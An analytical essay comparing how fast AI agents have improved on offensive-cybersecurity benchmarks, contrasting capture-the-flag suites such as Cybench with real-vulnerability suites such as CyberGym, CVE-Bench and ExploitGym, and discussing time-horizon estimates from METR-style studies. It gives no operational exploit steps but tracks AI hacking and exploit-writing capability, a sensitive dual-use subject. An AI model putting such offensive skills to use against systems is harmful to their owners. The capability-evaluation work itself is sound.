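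The GPT row uses OpenAI scores that Peters cites. Between August and November 2025, the score on CVE-Bench rose from 40 to 80 percent and the score on the CTF set from 27 to 76 percent. OpenAI reports pass@12 for its CTF puzzles and pass@1 for CVE-Bench, so the two columns in that row aren't strictly comparable.

Success rose faster on CTF benchmarks than on real vulnerabilities in the first four rows, and at about the same rate in the last. Each gap is small enough to have another explanation, and the four Claude and GPT rows combine results from different setups or counting methods. Still, success on real vulnerabilities did not clearly rise faster in any row.

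### Which suites filled up first

Cybench reached its ceiling before CyberGym did. Claude Opus 4.6 solved essentially every puzzle in it in February 2026, about 18 months after the suite came out. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) gives that score as pass@30, which would mean the model needed up to 30 tries. The outside notes describe it as pass@1 averaged over 30 trials per puzzle. The second description is more likely, because Anthropic reported the neighbouring models that way and 30 trials could easily be mistaken for pass@30.

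The top score on CyberGym reached 83.1 percent in April 2026, about five months after Opus 4.5 reached a similar score on Cybench, a capture-the-flag benchmark. The top scores on the two benchmarks are closer than they look, because a CyberGym agent also fails if it crashes the program through a bug other than the intended one. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's finding that frontier models cause some crash in at least 95 percent of CyberGym tasks. It considers Mythos Preview to have essentially saturated both benchmarks.

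Scores rose faster on CyberGym, though. The best score went from 18 to 83 percent in less than 11 months. On Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 18 percent in June 2024, and no Claude model reached 82 percent until 17 months later. But Cybench scores hardly changed for the first eight of those months, then rose quickly in 2025. Models that reason at length before acting emerged in late 2024. CyberGym came out in mid-2025, so all of its results date from the period of rapid gains.

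OpenAI's two suites give no clear order, since the company retired its CTF set and CVE-Bench as saturated in the same system card.

Agents have reached the ceiling on Cybench's 40 puzzles but not on CTFs in general. Opus 4.6 solved 100 percent of the Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran but 46 percent of the 285 in CTF-Archive-Diamond, a harder set that CAISI assembled. The second score is lower than its CyberGym score. Agents have also quickly reached the ceiling on some benchmarks of real vulnerabilities. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench consists of 405 Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold money on a public ledger) that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 100 percent on it, with eight attempts allowed per contract.

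Progress on CTFs has also helped people with little training. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which novices and technically skilled users struggled with harder CTF puzzles, even with eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025. RAND says that users without security expertise can now solve all of those puzzles with an agent such as Claude Code. Part of that gain comes from replacing a chatbot with an agent that can run commands itself.

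### Time horizons

Percentages and odds both depend on how hard a suite's tasks are. In time-horizon studies, researchers try to put different suites on one scale by estimating how long each task would take a human expert. METR introduced the method for software tasks. Researchers fit a curve to a model's successes and failures, and the model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

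The curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(h / t)

where t is the time a person would need, h is the horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the odds are 1. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds on every task by 2^β.

The conversion from odds to doublings depends heavily on β. If β is 1, CyberGym's 22-fold rise in odds would be about 4.5 doublings in ten and a half months, or one every 2.3 months. If β is 2, it would be one every 4.7 months. In either case, the changes in scaffold and budget would inflate the estimated rate of progress.

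In an early study from June 2025, Peters estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every five months and had reached six minutes for the best models. He used mostly puzzles. Three of his five benchmarks were CTF contests, and all of his longer tasks came from those three, so he planned to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym. He also planned to repeat each test several times and pay a security expert to estimate task lengths.

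*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* had estimated the 50 percent horizon at about one hour, ten times Peters's estimate. The figure came from a single Hack The Box competition in March 2025, which attracted 8,129 human teams and where the researchers ran an AI track. Two AI teams entered four agents between them, and the best agent finished in the top 10 percent.

The gap shows how much the estimates depend on which people the researchers time. The contest figure measures a median participant's effort. Peters took many of his times from Cybench, which records the fastest human team's time on each puzzle. In a discussion of *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, he agreed that using the fastest times could largely explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

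Lyptus Research published the larger study in 2026, with 291 tasks and help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had horizons of about three hours.

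*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a secondary summary of the study, lists its seven component benchmarks and the range of human times in each:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | short terminal commands | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | commands written from plain instructions | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | CTF puzzles | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
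| NYU CTF | CTF puzzles from a university-level contest | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | CTF puzzles from professional contests | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours |
| CVE-Bench | real flaws in web applications | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | real flaws, mainly in C and C++ programs | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

The study's tasks based on real flaws are all longer than two hours. Until recently the models' horizons were far below that, so command tasks and CTF puzzles largely determine the trend. The 9.8- and 5.7-month figures therefore can't show whether progress on real flaws was faster. Lyptus has published its data, so anyone could fit a separate trend to CVE-Bench and CyberGym, but the result would be rough because their tasks cover such a narrow range of lengths.

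When the researchers raised GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent pace. The increase probably overstates the effect of the extra tokens, because the researchers reran only the tasks that the model had failed, which could raise its score even at the same budget but never lower it. The 10.5-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because the longest human time in the list is 6.8 hours.

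AISI's estimates come entirely from its suite of narrow tasks, which Epoch AI classifies as CTF challenges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard than Lyptus's 50 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI doesn't know whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

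By then the suite was too easy to measure them well. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI keeps the cap low because without it success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. Human experts have timed just over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates.

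The two studies' recent doubling times, 5.7 and 4.7 months, are close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software tasks. AI agents have therefore improved at similar rates on hacking puzzles and general programming, which makes a sudden advance in security skills alone less likely, at least up to February 2026.

### Explaining the difference in pace

CyberGym scores trail Cybench scores, and much of the gap comes from CyberGym's longer tasks. In Lyptus's ranges, the shortest Cybench puzzle takes 37 minutes and the shortest CyberGym task almost three hours. In the formula above, with β set to 1, a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours has an 83 percent chance on a 37-minute task and a 32 percent chance on one lasting 6.5 hours. It would score higher on Cybench even if it were equally good at both kinds of work. As its horizon grew, its CyberGym score would reach a given level some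 months after its Cybench score did.

Large codebases presumably add to the difficulty. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent on CyberGym has to trace a path through a whole repository, from the point where the program reads its input to the flaw. Few capture-the-flag puzzles require this. But reading code limits the newest models less than it limited Sonnet 4. The Decoder reports that XBOW found Mythos Preview to be even better at reading code than at writing it. Even when the flaw was purely in the code, XBOW's tests had worse results without access to the running program than without the source code.

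Better scaffolds have raised scores on both kinds of suite. In *CyberEvolver*'s experiments, the same four models attempted CVE-Bench and the 200 puzzles of NYU CTF Bench. Revising the scaffold between attempts, compared with 16 plain attempts, raised the average odds as follows:

- 1.8-fold on the CTF puzzles, where the solve rate went from 25.7 to 38.1 percent;
- 2.2-fold on CVE-Bench with the zero-day prompt;
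- 1.4-fold on CVE-Bench with the one-day prompt.

The CTF figure falls between the two CVE-Bench figures, so *CyberEvolver* provides no evidence that scaffolds help more on real flaws. Scaffolds may still have raised the published scores more on real flaws than on CTFs. Companies have spent months building systems for CyberGym, and nobody appears to have put comparable effort into Cybench, perhaps because models were solving it without help.

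Anthropic had regarded its models' CTF skills as by-products of general improvement, but for Sonnet 4.5 it assigned a small team to improve finding and patching vulnerabilities. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If that training had mainly helped with real code, CyberGym, the benchmark closest to the team's work, should have gained more than Cybench between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The odds of success rose 1.9-fold on CyberGym and 2.3-fold on Cybench, though Cybench has only 40 puzzles, so the comparison can't rule out a modest effect.

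Training can also inflate CTF scores. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* warns that results on public suites such as Cybench may be distorted because models train on the published puzzles. Cybench's puzzles had been public since at least August 2024, before most of the models in the table finished training. The public records of CyberGym's flaws rarely spell out a solution, so some of Cybench's lead in 2025 could come from memorized solutions. If so, the true rates of progress on the two benchmarks would be closer together.

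Task length and memorised puzzles can explain the lag even if agents' underlying skill is the same on both kinds of benchmark. I find no strong case that agents improved at different rates on CTFs and on reproducing known vulnerabilities.

Exploit writing is the exception. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, two months apart, the odds of success roughly doubled on both CyberGym and CTF-Archive-Diamond. On ExploitGym, they rose about 12-fold, though part of that may reflect the extra instructions that Mythos Preview received. Epoch AI reports that ExploitGym's developers think 60 to 70 percent of its flaws can be exploited with the standard defenses off. Allowing for the unexploitable flaws would make the 12-fold rise slightly larger.

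Epoch AI's combined index of about 15 cyber benchmarks shows the same jump. Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-Bench and AISI's simulated networks. Three of those four use real flaws, and none is a set of separate CTF puzzles. Cybench and CyberGym could contribute little because scores on both were already near the maximum, so a comparison limited to them would have missed most of the change in April 2026.
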